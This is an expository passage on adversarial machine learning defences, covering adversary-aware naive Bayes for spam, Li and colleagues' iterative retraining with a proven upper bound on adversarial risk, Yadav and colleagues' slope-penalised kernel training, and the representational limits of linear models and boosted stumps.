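In spam experiments by Dalvi and colleagues, the adjusted filter greatly outperformed ordinary naive Bayes against the attacker it was designed for. But it is not quite the same kind of classifier. It still estimates word frequencies as naive Bayes does, but it calculates the probability of an altered spam message by summing over the messages it might have come from, and the result is generally not a product of word probabilities. The method therefore shows that naive Bayes's estimates can be reused, but it is weaker evidence that naive Bayes itself can be robust.

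### Retraining any learner until the attacker runs out of new examples

The retraining method of Li and colleagues leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. It repeats four steps:

1. Train the classifier.
2. Find the attacker's best alteration of each malicious training example.
3. Add any alterations that are not already in the training set, labelled as malicious.
4. Train again, and stop when there are no new alterations to add.

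In their experiments, this took between 5 and 20 rounds.

Naive Bayes can learn from the added examples because they change its word counts. For example, a word that occurs in 5% of spam and 20% of legitimate email has a weight of −1.56. If the attacker adds it to every spam message, and training includes both the original and altered copies, the word occurs in 52.5% of the training spam. Its weight becomes 1.49, so adding it makes a message look more like spam. But legitimate messages that contain the word also become more likely to be blocked, and the attacker may switch to other words.

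Li and colleagues prove that the final training loss is an upper bound on the adversarial risk, the loss when the attacker makes the best alteration of every malicious training example. The loop stops only when all of those alterations are already in the training set, so the final training loss includes the loss on each one. It also includes the losses on the original malicious examples and on alterations from earlier rounds. None of these losses can be negative, so the total is at least as large as the adversarial risk.

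Suppose a malicious example and the two altered versions added to the training data have losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The training loss is their sum, 0.9, but the attacker can use only one version, so the loss they cause is at most 0.5. Reducing the training loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the damage, though the actual damage may be well below it. On emails represented by 30 word features, the training loop did nearly as well as an algorithm that minimises the adversarial risk directly but can't handle many more features than that.

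The proof assumes that the simulated attacker finds the best alteration, so the bound may not hold if a real attacker finds a better one. Li and colleagues also prove a version that allows for an imperfect search and holds with high probability. The bound covers only the training examples. Deleting or reweighting the added examples to restore the balance between classes removes the guarantee.

In tests on word frequencies and handwritten digits, retraining made logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a neural network almost insensitive to how easily the attacker could make changes. Their accuracy on unaltered inputs was never significantly worse, and was sometimes better. When the features recorded only whether each word was present, retraining made all three models and naive Bayes harder to evade. The two linear models and naive Bayes could still only produce flat boundaries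 in these experiments, so their improvement must have come from changes in their weights.

Retraining still worked when it assumed a different formula for penalizing changes than the one the attacker used. But the simulated attacker searched in the same way during training and testing. In a harder test, the PDF classifiers that Tong and colleagues retrained remained vulnerable to a different attack program.

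### Adversarial training for kernel machines

For kernel machines, Yadav and colleagues replace the search for altered examples with a penalty on steep scores. If an L-infinity attacker can change every feature by ε, the score near a training example can move by about ε times the sum of its slopes, ignoring their signs. For two classes, training minimises

Σ ℓᵢ(f(xᵢ)) + ε Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ + (λ/2)‖f‖²

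Here ℓᵢ is the logistic loss on example i, ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes, and the last term is the usual penalty on complicated functions. The logistic loss can't rise faster than the score falls, so the slope penalty covers the worst increase in loss as long as the score is roughly linear within the attacker's reach. This linear approximation becomes less reliable as ε grows.

With two classes, the problem is convex, but the solution has many more coefficients than an ordinary kernel machine. An ordinary machine has one for each training example, and this one adds another for every feature of every example. With 784-pixel images, that makes 785 times as many. Ordinary training searches the same space of functions but never selects one that uses the extra terms. With more than two classes, the problem is no longer convex, and Yadav and colleagues solve it approximately. The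 method also needs a smooth kernel, which rules out the Laplacian.

They report that the method made logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel harder to evade. When they estimated how much 388 images of clothing had to be changed to evade each model, the adversarially trained kernel model was the hardest to evade, ahead of two neural networks trained against the same maximum perturbation of 8/255. But it had the lowest accuracy on unaltered clothing images of the 13 models in their main comparison.

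This test is less demanding than the one for trees because the kernel machine was already hard to evade. On Japanese characters at a budget of 40/255, the kernel machine kept 73.4% accuracy without adversarial training, while an adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0% and a fully connected network 20.1%. Here, the choice of learner mattered more than adversarial training. However, 40/255 is far larger than the budget Yadav and colleagues used to train the networks on clothing, and adversarial training often protects poorly against changes larger than those used in training.

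### Boundaries that training can't reach

Retraining can't overcome a limit on the boundaries a learner can represent, such as the one on linear classifiers in the line-drawing example. The retraining loop may still finish, but with a high training loss, and a high upper bound offers little protection.

Boosted stumps have a similar limitation. Suppose an input is malicious when exactly one of two features is high. A sum of stumps gives each feature a separate contribution, so the scores for "both high" and "both low" have the same total as the scores for "only the first high" and "only the second high". Classifying all four cases correctly would require the first total to be negative and the second positive, which is impossible. Trees with two levels can represent this pattern, but the attacker's best value for one feature then depends on the other, so the simple calculation that certifies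 stumps no longer works. Training has to use a slower search or a looser bound.
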